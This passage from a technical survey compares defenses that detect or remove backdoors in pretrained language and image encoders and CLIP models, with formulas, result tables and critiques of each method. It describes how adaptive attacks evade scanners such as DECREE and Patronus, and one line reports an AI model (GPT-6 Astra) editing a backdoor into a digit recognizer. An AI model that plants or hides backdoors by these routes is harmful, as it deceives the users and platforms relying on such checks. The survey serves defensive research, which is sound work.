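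r = (suspect − trusted)² / H

H is the curvature, or how sharply the error on clean data rises as the weight moves away from a good value. The defender estimates it from squared gradients on her clean examples. A theory that treats training as a kind of diffusion predicts that the squared drift in ordinary fine-tuning is roughly proportional to the curvature, so r should be similar for most weights. Poisoned training also moves weights that matter to the trigger but hardly affect the error on clean data, so these weights have a high r.

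Suppose two weights have each drifted by 0.1, so the squared drift is 0.01. If their curvatures are 0.02 and 0.0001, their scores are 0.5 and 100. The method converts each score into a probability p that the weight is clean, and sets

purified = trusted + p × (suspect − trusted)

The first weight would keep most of its change, and the second would return almost to its trusted value. A short round of fine-tuning follows, as in Fine-mixing.

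With only eight clean examples per class, Fine-purifying reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) across four tasks and two models to 23.6%, compared with 36.5% for Fine-mixing. Fine-purifying also had slightly higher clean accuracy, at 86.2% versus 85.6%. Some backdoors largely survived both methods. In duplicate-question detection, for example, a rare-word trigger still worked on BERT 61% of the time after Fine-purifying and 74% after Fine-mixing.

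To check whether the score finds the right weights, Zhang, Chen and colleagues used an attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding, so they knew exactly which weights were harmful. The score placed 98.7% of them in the top 1%. The squared drift without the curvature placed 95.4% of them there, yet a defense based on it left an average ASR of 38.1%, no better than random mixing. Finding one word's altered embedding is evidently too easy to show whether a method can find a backdoor spread through the network.

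### A small distance doesn't make a model clean

If a backdoor needs weights to move, a model that has hardly moved from a trusted copy might seem safe. But distance adds up all the changes without regard to what they do together. Imagine a neuron with 10,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1, and an attacker who changes every incoming weight by 0.01. The distance from the trusted weights is

√(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1

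On a typical input, most of the changes cancel and the neuron's output shifts by about 1, but on the input whose signs match those of the changes, it shifts by 100. If the defender keeps only a random fifth of the changes, the shift on that input is still about 20.

Attackers can also deliberately keep the backdoored weights close to the clean ones. Jin and colleagues add the squared distance from the clean weights as a penalty, both while planting their backdoor and while hiding it, which helps the encoder keep its original performance. A defender would use the same formula to remove a backdoor. GPT-6 Astra changed only six weights when it edited a backdoor into a digit recognizer.

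The direction of a weight update can reveal more than its size. Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned fine-tuning of a vision-language model and found that the two updates had almost the same strength along their main directions, most of which matched to within 30 degrees. But in the poisoned models, one direction was more than 70 degrees from any in the clean update, and removing such directions eliminated the backdoor.

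Staying close to a trusted model during training also doesn't guarantee that the trained model picks up nothing unwanted. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues trained a model on number sequences written by another model that was instructed to love cats. After full fine-tuning, the trained model named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time. With LoRA at rank 1, the tightest setting, it did so 87% of the time. Adding a weight penalty to a higher-rank LoRA also strengthened the preference. In a related experiment with full fine-tuning, penalizing the distance from the pretrained weights strengthened the hidden preference too, though only slightly. These experiments involved hidden preferences rather than triggers.

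A suspect checkpoint's distance from the trusted copy settles whether it needs purifying only when that distance is zero. If a file is presented as an unmodified copy of a standard model, the user can compare its checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) with the official one. If they match, there is nothing to purify.

### Finding a copy to trust

Weight mixing pairs each weight with its counterpart in the other model. In two separately trained networks with the same design, weights in the same position usually play different roles, so the reference model has to come from the same pretraining run as the suspect one. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (2024) lists two suitable sources: the pretrained model that the suspect one came from, and another model derived from the same pretrained weights.

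A related model can work nearly as well as the original. Zhang, Chen and colleagues replaced the original BERT with a version adapted to finance and the original RoBERTa with one adapted to law. With these substitutes, Fine-purifying left average ASRs of 26.5% on BERT and 27.0% on RoBERTa, compared with 28.8% and 18.4% with the originals. Fine-mixing still worked, though it too did worse on RoBERTa. Using a related model means trusting whoever made it.

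Both methods fail if the backdoor was already in the pretrained weights, because resetting a weight then restores the attacker's value. A user who suspects the base model has no obvious reference unless an independent party has trained a clean, related model. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) studies a backdoor that leaks the data a user later fine-tunes the model on. It rules out weight mixing in that setting because the user has neither the clean dataset nor the clean model that such defenses require.

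### MIMIC: a new encoder instead of a trusted one

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents MIMIC, a method for training a replacement for a suspect image encoder when there is no trusted copy. MIMIC uses distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", here the suspect encoder. The student has the same design as the teacher but starts from random weights, and it sees only images that the defender believes to be clean.

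The student's training objective has three parts:

1. Its final vector for each image should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
2. It should give similar vectors to altered versions of the same image and different vectors to different images, as in ordinary pretraining without labels.
3. At each layer, it should respond most strongly to the same regions of the image as the teacher does.

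In the third part, the method estimates the mutual information between each layer's output and the final vector, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It gives more weight to layers with higher mutual information, which tend to be the later ones. Han, Sun and colleagues treat mutual information as a guide to where the useful knowledge lies.

Starting from random weights isn't enough to remove the backdoor. In one test, a student trained without the third part had an ASR of 69%, although it had never seen the trigger. Using all three parts lowered the ASR to 1.4%. Averaged over six combinations of pretraining data and task, MIMIC reduced BadEncoder's ASR from 97.7% to 8.1%, while accuracy stayed around 76%. Fine-tuning the encoder on the same clean images left an ASR of 17.5% and an accuracy of 68.2%. When an attacker trained the encoder to make clean and triggered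 information hard for MIMIC to distinguish, the ASR was only 33.3% before MIMIC was applied and 11.9% afterward.

Jin and colleagues instead supplied MIMIC with a clean reference encoder, and their dormant backdoor still returned after later fine-tuning.

MIMIC's effect on encoders without a backdoor is less certain than it appears in the paper. The three accuracies reported for purified clean encoders match those for purified backdoored encoders to the second decimal place, which is very unlikely for separate training runs. Both sets of results may be from the same runs, in which case they don't show how much accuracy a clean encoder loses.

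The larger obstacle is the amount of data the defender needs. Han, Sun and colleagues gave the defender 4% of the pretraining images, which is only 2,000 for CIFAR-10. For CLIP, 4% would be 16 million image-text pairs, and the defender would have to believe that most of them were clean.

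## Cleaning a language encoder before the task is known: RECIPE and Patronus

Two methods for language encoders need far less clean data than MIMIC, and they need no trusted copy. RECIPE shrinks the encoder's weights while retraining it on clean text. Patronus searches for the triggers and then trains the encoder to ignore them.

Both can run before anyone has chosen a task, so a platform such as Hugging Face could clean a checkpoint once for all its later users. Without a task, the platform can't use accuracy to decide when to stop, and its goal has to concern the encoder alone:

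encoder(text with trigger) ≈ encoder(same text without trigger)

If this holds, practically any head will give both texts the same label. The cleaned encoder must also stay useful for tasks the platform can't foresee.

Researchers mostly test such defenses on three task-agnostic backdoors. NeuBA, by Zhang and colleagues, ties each trigger to an arbitrary fixed vector. POR, from *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), also ties triggers to fixed vectors, but arranges the vectors in a regular pattern to reach as many labels as possible. BERT learns by predicting hidden words, and *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) trains it to predict random words whenever a trigger is present. *UOR* (2023) describes BadPre as a way to disrupt a model, not to force a label, but in the tests below BadPre's best trigger forced a single label about 99% of the time.

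### RECIPE: shrinking weights while retraining on clean text

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, guessed that triggered texts might activate different neurons from clean texts, because a backdoor has nothing to do with predicting words. Across the 36,864 neurons in the wide middle layers of BERT's twelve blocks, they measured what share of the neurons active on triggered texts were also active on clean ones. The overlap was high in a clean BERT and low in backdoored ones.

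Fine-pruning would delete the neurons that clean text leaves idle. Zhu, Cui and colleagues argue that these aren't necessarily the backdoor's neurons and that deleting them can damage the model. RECIPE instead continues the original pretraining with a penalty on large weights. It minimizes

L = Σ ‖Wᵢ‖ + L_PT

Here ‖Wᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in layer i, and L_PT is the pretraining error, which for BERT is the error in predicting hidden words. In BERT, the sum over layers covers the weights leading into the twelve middle layers, and RECIPE freezes everything else.

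The gradient of ‖W‖ is W/‖W‖, so under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the penalty multiplies the whole layer by (1 − η/‖W‖) at each step. Every weight shrinks by the same proportion. L_PT pushes a weight back up if it helps to predict words, but not if it serves only the trigger, because the clean texts never activate it. Weights that hold useful knowledge presumably shrink too if those texts don't exercise them.

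The next table shows each term's contribution on a BERT with the BadPre backdoor, after fine-tuning on film reviews. The ASR is for the attacker's best trigger.

| Objective | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No purification | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Pretraining error only | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| Weight penalty only | 19.9% | 82.6% |
| Both | 12.7% | 90.1% |

Training on clean text alone leaves the backdoor working, as expected from earlier sections. The penalty alone removes most of the backdoor but damages the model. When both were used, but with a tenth of the usual penalty, accuracy was 91.7% and the ASR 96.8%, so a defender who judged by accuracy would have preferred the model with the working backdoor.

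### RECIPE's results and its demand for data

Zhu, Cui and colleagues purified each checkpoint with 20,000 unlabeled passages from a collection of books, then fine-tuned it on three tasks. The table shows the best trigger's ASR before and after purification, and the number in brackets is clean accuracy after purification.

| Checkpoint | Film reviews | Hateful posts | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
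| BERT, NeuBA | 100% → 12.3% (90.1%) | 100% → 5.5% (95.5%) | 99.6% → 6.6% (90.2%) |
| BERT, POR | 100% → 15.2% (90.6%) | 99.9% → 6.2% (95.4%) | 97.4% → 10.9% (90.5%) |
| BERT, BadPre | 99.3% → 12.7% (90.1%) | 99.0% → 5.3% (95.0%) | 98.8% → 5.3% (90.0%) |
| RoBERTa, NeuBA | 100% → 12.4% (93.0%) | 100% → 5.5% (95.6%) | 100% → 18.6% (89.9%) |

The paper's headline result, a fall in average ASR from 99.88% to 8.10%, is the first row's average across tasks. It uses only the most effective trigger for each task, so it describes a strong attacker. Averaged over all six NeuBA triggers, ASR fell from 89% to 7%. Accuracy never dropped by more than 2.1 points. Allowing for ordinary classification errors, little of the backdoor is left in most cells.

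The number of neurons that fire only on triggered texts is a poor test of whether a backdoor is gone. For NeuBA on film reviews, that number fell by only about a quarter, from 2,065 to 1,535, while the ASR fell from 100% to 12%.

RECIPE needs little text. With 1,000 passages, less than 0.001% of the pretraining data, the best POR trigger still worked on 23% of film reviews and the best NeuBA trigger on 13%. For BadPre, 50 passages gave an ASR of 14.9% and an accuracy of 89.2%, while five passages gave an ASR of 22.6% and an accuracy of 86.2%. This fits the results for the separate terms, in which the penalty removed the backdoor and the text preserved accuracy. The text can also come from outside the pretraining data. With 20,000 web pages, the average ASR for POR was 10.1%.

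The method also worked against trigger phrases such as "at noon", though less completely, leaving an ASR of 23.6% on film reviews. It worked on some image encoders but less well on a vision transformer, where one NeuBA trigger still succeeded 68% of the time in a waste-sorting task.

### Where RECIPE is less certain

To test RECIPE against an attacker who knows the method, Zhu, Cui and colleagues planted POR while applying the same weight penalty, so that the backdoor would work with small weights. RECIPE lowered the best trigger's ASR to 16.9% on film reviews, 6.0% on hateful posts and 4.5% on news. This is a mild test, because an attacker could also simulate the whole of RECIPE while planting the backdoor, or put the backdoor in the parts of BERT that RECIPE freezes.

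A more practical problem is knowing when to stop training. The researchers trained for four epochs against POR, eight against BadPre and ten against NeuBA, but a platform doesn't know which attack it faces, if any. Stopping early is risky because the BadPre backdoor faded sharply only by the end of the third epoch. The platform could always train for ten epochs, but the test on a clean BERT used the four-epoch setup, so it didn't measure how ten would affect a clean model's accuracy. In that test, BERT lost at most 0.5 points of accuracy on the three tasks. A clean RoBERTa lost 1.7 points on film reviews and less on the others.

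The results above are also for full fine-tuning, in which the user updates all the weights. In *Obliviate*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) purified a RoBERTa model with the POR backdoor, froze it and trained only small added modules. On film reviews, the most effective trigger still worked 52% of the time with adapters, 40% with LoRA and 11% with prefix-tuning, which trains a few artificial vectors placed before the text. Accuracy was 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than without purification. Full fine-tuning can repair the weights that purification shrank, but the damage remains if the user freezes them, which limits how aggressively the platform can purify the model.

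Kim and colleagues' own defense leaves the encoder unchanged. During task training, it enlarges the weights of the added modules and discourages attention from concentrating on a single word, much like the penalty in PURE. With this defense, the most effective trigger's ASR was 3% to 9%. But the defense needs the user's task data, so it can't replace cleaning by the platform.

### Patronus: searching for words that collapse the encoder's output

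Searching for triggers is harder in text than in images. A defender can follow a gradient to an image trigger because pixel values can change gradually, but words are discrete, so text can't be adjusted in the same way.

An earlier method, *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023), avoids the problem by optimizing artificial word vectors, instead of searching for real words, until the encoder produces one of the attacker's fixed outputs. It correctly classified 92.8% of 960 models as clean or backdoored. To protect a finished classifier, it then checks for inputs that produce the same outputs. This suits a frozen encoder. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues argue that full fine-tuning changes the outputs, so they no longer match the stored ones, while the trigger words stay the same. Patronus therefore searches for the trigger words.

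It relies on how task-agnostic backdoors distort the encoder's vectors. In a clean BERT, adding a trigger word to a text barely changed its vector. The cosine similarity between the vectors with and without the trigger was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In a backdoored BERT, it was 0.08. Different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99 in the backdoored model, compared with 0.65 in the clean one. The backdoored model placed texts with different triggers in separate regions of the vector space.

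The search works as follows:

1. Pick eight candidate words at random and insert each into copies of some clean texts.
2. Compute a loss that is low when texts with the same candidate have similar vectors and differ from all the other texts.
3. Use the gradient to estimate which replacement for each candidate would lower the loss most, try the best few, and keep the best combinations.
4. Repeat, then start new rounds that exclude the triggers already found.

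For a text i and another text p with the same candidate, the loss is

−log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ / τ) ]

where the z's are the texts' vectors scaled to length 1, a runs over all texts except i, and τ is set to 0.5. Suppose there are only two other texts: p, and text i without the candidate. With the similarities measured above, the loss is about 0.15 for a real trigger in the backdoored model and 1.06 for an ordinary word in the clean one.

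The third step estimates the effect of replacing an old word with a new one as (e_new − e_old)·g, where e_old and e_new are the words' embeddings and g is the gradient at the old word. This is a linear approximation, so the search has to test its best suggestions on the real model.

Finally, a verification step accepts a candidate only if it moves texts' vectors far from the originals (similarity below 0.4) and makes them nearly identical to one another (similarity above 0.9). In one backdoored BERT, the planted triggers scored at most 0.17 on the first measure and at least 0.999 on the second. Candidates from a clean BERT scored at least 0.88 on the first and at most 0.74 on the second.

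### How often the search succeeds

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues built 436 models with NeuBA or POR backdoors, and Patronus flagged all but one of them. It also flagged none of 15 clean models, but this is weak evidence that false alarms would be rare across a large hub, because a scanner that wrongly flags 15% of clean models would have a 9% chance of the same result.

Finding every trigger is harder than finding one. With five rounds, the search recovered 99% to 100% of triggers that were single tokens (the pieces into which a language model splits text), such as "dh". It recovered 77% to 86% of whole words such as "pulchritude", which the model splits into several tokens. Patronus looks for these in a separate list of 7,000 words and can't find any that aren't on it. Each search usually fails altogether on the other kind of trigger, as both did on POR models, so a defender has to run both.

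The attacker had planted only about half of the flagged triggers. The others were words that had much the same effect, apparently because the attacker planted several triggers at once. Flagging them does not harm the defense, since an attacker could use them too.

### Weakening the triggers and reusing them

Patronus uses the triggers it finds in three ways. The simplest is a filter that blocks any input containing one, and the other two change the model's weights.

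Adversarial pretraining cleans the encoder itself. It minimizes the sum of two squared differences:

‖M(x + t) − M(x)‖² + λ ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖²

M is the encoder in training, M₀ is a frozen copy of the suspect encoder, x is a clean text, t is a found trigger, and λ balances the two terms. The first term trains M so that the trigger doesn't change a text's vector, which is what a platform needs. With this term alone, M could give every text the same vector. The second term prevents this by keeping the vectors of clean texts close to those from M₀. M₀ can serve as the reference because the suspect encoder behaves normally on clean text.

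In adversarial fine-tuning, the user, who has labels, adds the triggers already found to copies of the training examples, keeps the correct labels and trains on both versions. In plots of the resulting vectors, triggered and clean texts formed separate clusters that each got the right labels, whereas adversarial pretraining merged them. The fine-tuned model still distinguishes triggered text from clean text, but the trigger no longer controls its predictions.

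This table gives averages over nine tasks for a BERT with one version of POR. (Some of the paper's figures for NeuBA and the other version duplicate each other, so they are less reliable.)

| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 85.6% |
| RECIPE | 21.1% | 84.9% |
| Adversarial pretraining | 13.4% | 85.8% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 11.0% | 86.0% |
| Clean BERT, no defense | 11.5% | 85.8% |

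On average, both versions of Patronus come close to the clean model. One result was weaker: in detecting offensive posts, adversarial pretraining left an ASR of 45.6%, compared with 30.9% for clean BERT. Adversarial pretraining took three epochs of about five and a half minutes each and used 15 GB of graphics memory. It also worked on GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

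Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, warn that training a model away from the attacker's label can merely shift the trigger to another label, which the usual ASR doesn't reveal. To avoid this, their method makes the model's predictions match with and without the trigger, but it needs labels and known triggers. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions (a measure of how much they differ) is at most ε, the trigger can't change any label's probability by more than √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, for example, the trigger can add at most 10 percentage points to any label.

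### Attackers who expect the search

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, each suppressing one of the patterns the search relies on. Two mostly ruined the backdoor, one by keeping triggered texts close to clean ones and the other by spreading triggered texts out. The third made different triggers produce similar vectors and left POR strong. Patronus still found about 92% of those triggers, and adversarial pretraining lowered the ASR on news topics from 100% to 3.4%, compared with 4.2% for a clean model.

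These attackers all kept ordinary trigger words. *SynGhost* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses sentence structures as triggers instead, so a vocabulary search has no word to find. Its task-agnostic backdoor also withstood fine-pruning and two input filters. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues reply that triggers based on writing style are easy to notice, because they change much of the wording and give different texts almost identical vectors. That may help a user who monitors inputs, but it doesn't give Patronus a trigger to train against.

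When there are several triggers, the search can also miss some of them. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues say this hardly matters, because all the triggers lead to one shared region and repairing it disables the ones the search missed. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that different triggers lead to separate places. Still, in the adaptive test, the ASR fell to the clean level even at a setting where the search was less complete.

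Other papers report mixed results. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* found that training a model to ignore one backdoor weakened others, and compared this with training on clean text alone to separate the effect of unlearning from that of clean training. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the defender planted her own backdoor in a text encoder used for document search and then removed it, hoping to remove the attacker's too, but the attacker's remained. Fine-tuning that encoder on 27,500 clean examples didn't help either. On one set of questions, the answer score with the trigger was 25.6 before fine-tuning and 25.5 after, compared with 55.5 without the trigger.

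### Erasing without a search, or searching first

RECIPE makes fewer assumptions about the backdoor than Patronus does. It worked against BadPre, which doesn't aim for a fixed vector and so may not produce the tight clusters that Patronus looks for. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues tested Patronus only on NeuBA and POR. RECIPE might also weaken a trigger based on sentence structure, since it never needs to know the trigger. Its main weakness is that the platform can't tell whether it worked. Patronus removes what it finds more thoroughly, but when it finds nothing, the model may be clean or the trigger may be outside the vocabulary it searches.

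RECIPE changes every model it treats, including clean ones, and lowers accuracy by up to 1.7 points, or perhaps more with longer training. Patronus changes a model only if it finds a trigger, so a clean model that passes keeps its accuracy. However, the full search took very roughly half an hour to an hour per model in each mode, on a machine with eight high-end graphics cards. A faster version took under ten minutes but found only 59% to 78% of whole-word triggers. Wei and colleagues already thought it impractical to review every model when Hugging Face hosted about 60,000, and it now has more than three million public repositories.

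A platform could reserve the search for its most downloaded encoders. If the search finds triggers, adversarial pretraining is the better repair, and the platform can insert the same triggers afterwards to check that they no longer change the vectors. If the search finds nothing and the uploader is unknown, RECIPE offers some protection against backdoors the search can't detect, but it slightly reduces accuracy. The platform should also keep the original file, because users who plan to freeze the encoder may lose more from RECIPE than they gain.

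## Scanning image encoders for triggers: DECREE and its successors

Scanners for image classifiers have long reconstructed triggers by gradient descent. Neural Cleanse (2019), one of the best known, takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to every image. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that label is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is a candidate for the trigger.

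An encoder has no class labels for a scanner to try. A defender could build a classifier on the encoder and scan that instead, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that this works only if the defender happens to pick the right task. They planted a backdoor in an encoder, using a picture of the digit one from a house-number dataset as the target, and built three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse flags a model when its anomaly score exceeds 2. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, but a classifier for everyday objects scored 1.23 and one for traffic signs scored 1.49. The last two have no class for the digit one, so no label stood out. ABS, another scanner, also flagged only the house-number classifier.

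Many CLIP users never train a classifier, so they have none for a classifier scanner to inspect. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photo, the user compares its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of a truck", and picks the closest. This is called zero-shot classification.

Another option is to train a detector on clean and backdoored models. One such detector needs 2,048 of each, and producing one backdoored encoder can take 48 hours. At that rate, producing all 2,048 backdoored encoders one after another would take more than eleven years.

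### How DECREE searches for a patch

Feng and colleagues' method, DECREE, needs no labels because it relies on a side effect of the backdoor. BadEncoder ties every triggered image to one reference picture, so all triggered images get nearly the same vector. In one backdoored encoder, adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between random images from 0.24 to 0.99. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised it only from 0.22 to 0.29.

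DECREE therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the vectors of different images almost identical:

1. Start with a batch of 128 images and a random patch. The patch has a pattern t, which holds the colors, and a mask m, which holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. The patched image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t, so a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel completely and 0 leaves it alone. (The paper's formula swaps m and 1 − m, which doesn't fit its aim of making m small.)
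2. Pass the patched images through the encoder and compute the average cosine similarity between their vectors.
3. Adjust the mask and the pattern by gradient descent to minimize the sum of the mask values, while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
4. Divide the final sum by the largest total that the values in an image can have. For a color picture of 32 by 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.
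5. Flag the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1.

Suppose the search on one encoder finds a patch that replaces 90 pixels completely and another 60 by half. The mask adds up to 90 + 30 = 120, and the ratio is 120 / 3,072, or 0.039, so DECREE flags the encoder. On a second encoder, the smallest patch that works replaces 600 pixels, which gives a ratio of 0.195, so the encoder passes.

The threshold allows larger patches than it seems to, because the mask has one value per pixel while the denominator counts three color values per pixel. A patch that covers the whole picture therefore has a ratio of only 0.33, and a ratio of 0.1 corresponds to about 30% of the picture.

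The patch doesn't have to match the attacker's trigger exactly. In backdoored encoders, it tended to gather near the corner where the trigger had been, while in clean encoders it was scattered over the whole image. A scan of a small encoder took 15 to 20 seconds, since DECREE searches for one patch per encoder instead of one per label. The older scanners needed a trained classifier before they could start, and training it took over an hour.

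### Detection results

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored encoders and 111 clean ones. It flagged 330 of the backdoored encoders and 2 of the clean ones. Accuracy was 100% in 14 of the 18 combinations of attack, network and target, and 96.7% in three others.

The remaining combination, at 87.5%, involved CLIP encoders whose trigger the attacker had tied to text instead of a picture. The attacker uses many captions for the same target, such as "a photo of a one" and "a blurry photo of the one", so the vectors of triggered images are less tightly grouped. DECREE missed 3 of the 12 encoders with the target word "one". A slightly higher threshold would have caught them, but a defender who doesn't know the kind of attack has no reason to raise it.

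Two false positives out of 111 are consistent with a true false-positive rate from about 0.2% to 6%, which is a wide range for a platform that scans thousands of encoders. The detection rate also applies only to strong backdoors. For attacks with an image as the target, the researchers excluded any encoder with an attack success rate below 99%.

The defender needs neither the original pretraining data nor many images. When the researchers scanned encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with images from another dataset, the ratios clearly separated clean encoders from backdoored ones. The CLIP results above also come from other images, because CLIP's pretraining data isn't public. The average ratio for backdoored encoders was 0.037 with the usual 1,000 images and 0.034 with only 50. This makes sense because the attacker wants the trigger to work on any picture.

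### Attacks that DECREE misses

DECREE assumes that the trigger is small and that it makes the vectors of different images nearly identical. An attacker can avoid either condition.

An attack called CTRL, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, works on encoders, but DECREE missed it, with a ratio of about 0.23. Feng and colleagues had thought that triggers covering the whole image could hardly work on encoders. When they adapted two such attacks from classifiers, the ASR was about 10%, no better than chance with ten classes. More recent attacks are also hard to detect. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports that its triggers work across five datasets and six pretraining methods and strongly resist existing defenses. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that its attack is hard to detect, even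 with detectors designed for encoders trained without labels.

Feng and colleagues tested the assumption about similar vectors by adding a penalty to BadEncoder for similarity among the vectors of triggered images. The table gives averages over ten encoders at each penalty strength.

| Penalty | ASR | Clean accuracy | DECREE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7% | 76.2% | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 73.0% | 0.084 |
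| 1 | 69.9% | 72.5% | 0.140 |
| 2 | 31.0% | 72.1% | 0.276 |

They concluded that an attacker can't easily evade DECREE and keep a high attack success rate. However, the attack they tested had conflicting goals, because it pulled the embeddings of all triggered images toward that of a single picture while pushing them away from each other.

*Distribution Preserving Backdoor Attack in Self-supervised Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DRUPE, an attack that avoids this conflict. It spreads the vectors of triggered images among those of clean images, across the whole region that the target class occupies. The triggered images were about a third as similar to one another as in earlier attacks, with comparable ASR and clean accuracy. DECREE failed to detect the attack. In the tests reported in *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024), DECREE flagged a BadEncoder model but also missed a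 DRUPE one, although a classifier built on the DRUPE encoder with clean data had an ASR of 96.3%.

A flag from DECREE is therefore good evidence of a backdoor, but a pass does little to rule out one planted by an attacker who knows how the scanner works.

### CLIP-Inspector: one search per class

A backdoor in a CLIP model can also lie outside the encoders. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task with little compute by freezing both encoders and training a small network to generate part of the text prompt for each image. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that pays a provider to do this tuning, where the provider plants a backdoor in the small network. The encoders still match the official release, so scanning them does not reveal the backdoor.

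The finished model does have classes, which makes it possible to search them one at a time again. For each of 50 candidate classes, CLIP-Inspector looks for a single faint change to the whole image that maximizes, on average,

(similarity to this class) − (highest similarity to any other class)

No pixel may change by more than 4/255. The search uses 1,000 unlabeled images unrelated to the task and takes 32 steps per class. A scan of all 50 classes takes less than an hour on one data-center GPU.

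For the attacker's target class, the search quickly finds a change that works on most images, while for other classes it mostly fails. Each class c gets the score

S(c) = z_ASR(c) − z_loss(c)

where z is the number of standard deviations from the average over all classes. A high score means that the reconstructed trigger works often and that the search found it easily. CLIP-Inspector standardizes the scores once more and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

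That threshold looks too low by itself. If 50 scores follow a bell curve, the highest will usually exceed 2 by chance. But in one test, Jindal and colleagues discarded a high score because the reconstructed trigger worked on less than half the images. Applying that rule in every test would probably prevent most false alarms.

CLIP-Inspector correctly classified 47 of 50 models, one clean and four backdoored for each of ten datasets. It missed two backdoored models and flagged one clean one, but with only ten clean models, the false-positive rate is very uncertain. All three errors were on datasets whose classes the model itself separates poorly, such as types of aircraft. A version of Neural Cleanse adapted to these models did no better than guessing, partly because it searches for small patches and most of these triggers cover the whole image.

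The researchers also tested an attacker who trains the model to respond to the exact trigger but not to close copies of it. This lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 64%. By their count, CLIP-Inspector still caught eight of the ten models, though it would have been seven if they had applied the rule about weak triggers to every dataset.

A defender who has some labeled images from the task can also repair the model by adding the reconstructed trigger to the images, keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuning the small network. The next table compares this with other ways of fine-tuning, with results averaged over the ten datasets and five attacks, including the adaptive one.

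| Images used for fine-tuning | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 84.4% | 80.6% |
| Clean images | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Images with random noise | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| Images with a trigger reconstructed for the wrong class | 47.0% | 80.3% |
| Images with the trigger for the flagged class | 6.1% | 80.8% |

The comparison with the wrong class is the most useful. It shows that the repair works because the search found something close to the attacker's trigger, not just because training on altered images makes a model more robust.

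CLIP-Inspector also identified three backdoored CLIP image encoders without changes to the method, though three is a small sample. In tests by Jin and colleagues, it was the only one of seven defenses to detect and repair their dormant backdoor, and it did so only on CLIP models.

### InverTune: finding the target before the trigger

Trying every class is slow when there are many, and an attacker can tie a CLIP encoder's trigger to almost any phrase. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the likely target first, so it has to reconstruct only one trigger.

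1. The defender searches for one small change that makes CLIP misclassify as many images as possible, without choosing a target. In a backdoored model, the attacker's shortcut is the easiest way to cause errors, so the wrong answers pile up on the attacker's target. She counts how often the model picks each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels with and without the change, and takes the label with the largest increase.
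2. She reconstructs a trigger for that label, using a mask and a pattern as in DECREE. The search rewards similarity to the target's text. It penalizes a large mask, visible changes to the picture and large shifts in the image's vector.
3. She finds the layers and neurons whose activations change most when she adds the reconstructed trigger. She then fine-tunes only those neurons, so that they respond in the same way with and without it. A second term in the objective keeps the similarities between ordinary images and text close to their old values.

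The result of the first step can be very clear. In one model with "mushroom" as the target, the number of images labeled "mushroom" rose from 6 to 48,623 out of 50,000.

The next table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on ImageNet, with zero-shot accuracy in brackets. BadCLIP is an attack designed for CLIP that uses a patch optimized for the target.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | InverTune |
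|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 87.7% (58.2%) | 33.7% (54.1%) | 0.0% (56.1%) |
| Blended pattern | 96.4% (58.7%) | 64.1% (54.6%) | 0.1% (53.5%) |
| Warped image | 96.2% (58.6%) | 58.4% (54.6%) | 0.1% (54.8%) |
| BadEncoder | 80.1% (53.1%) | 19.7% (56.0%) | 1.0% (55.8%) |
| BadCLIP | 98.4% (58.3%) | 86.0% (54.2%) | 0.5% (55.3%) |

InverTune used 50,000 clean images, a tenth as many as the other defenses in the comparison, and took about two hours on one consumer graphics card. The images came from ImageNet's training set, which may have helped InverTune's accuracy on ImageNet. But it also did well at matching pictures from another dataset to their captions, where the ASR was at most 1.7% and accuracy fell by no more than about four points.

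The repair depends on a good reconstruction, as it does with CLIP-Inspector. When Sun and colleagues skipped the second step and fine-tuned with the general-purpose change from the first step, BadCLIP's ASR was still 54%.

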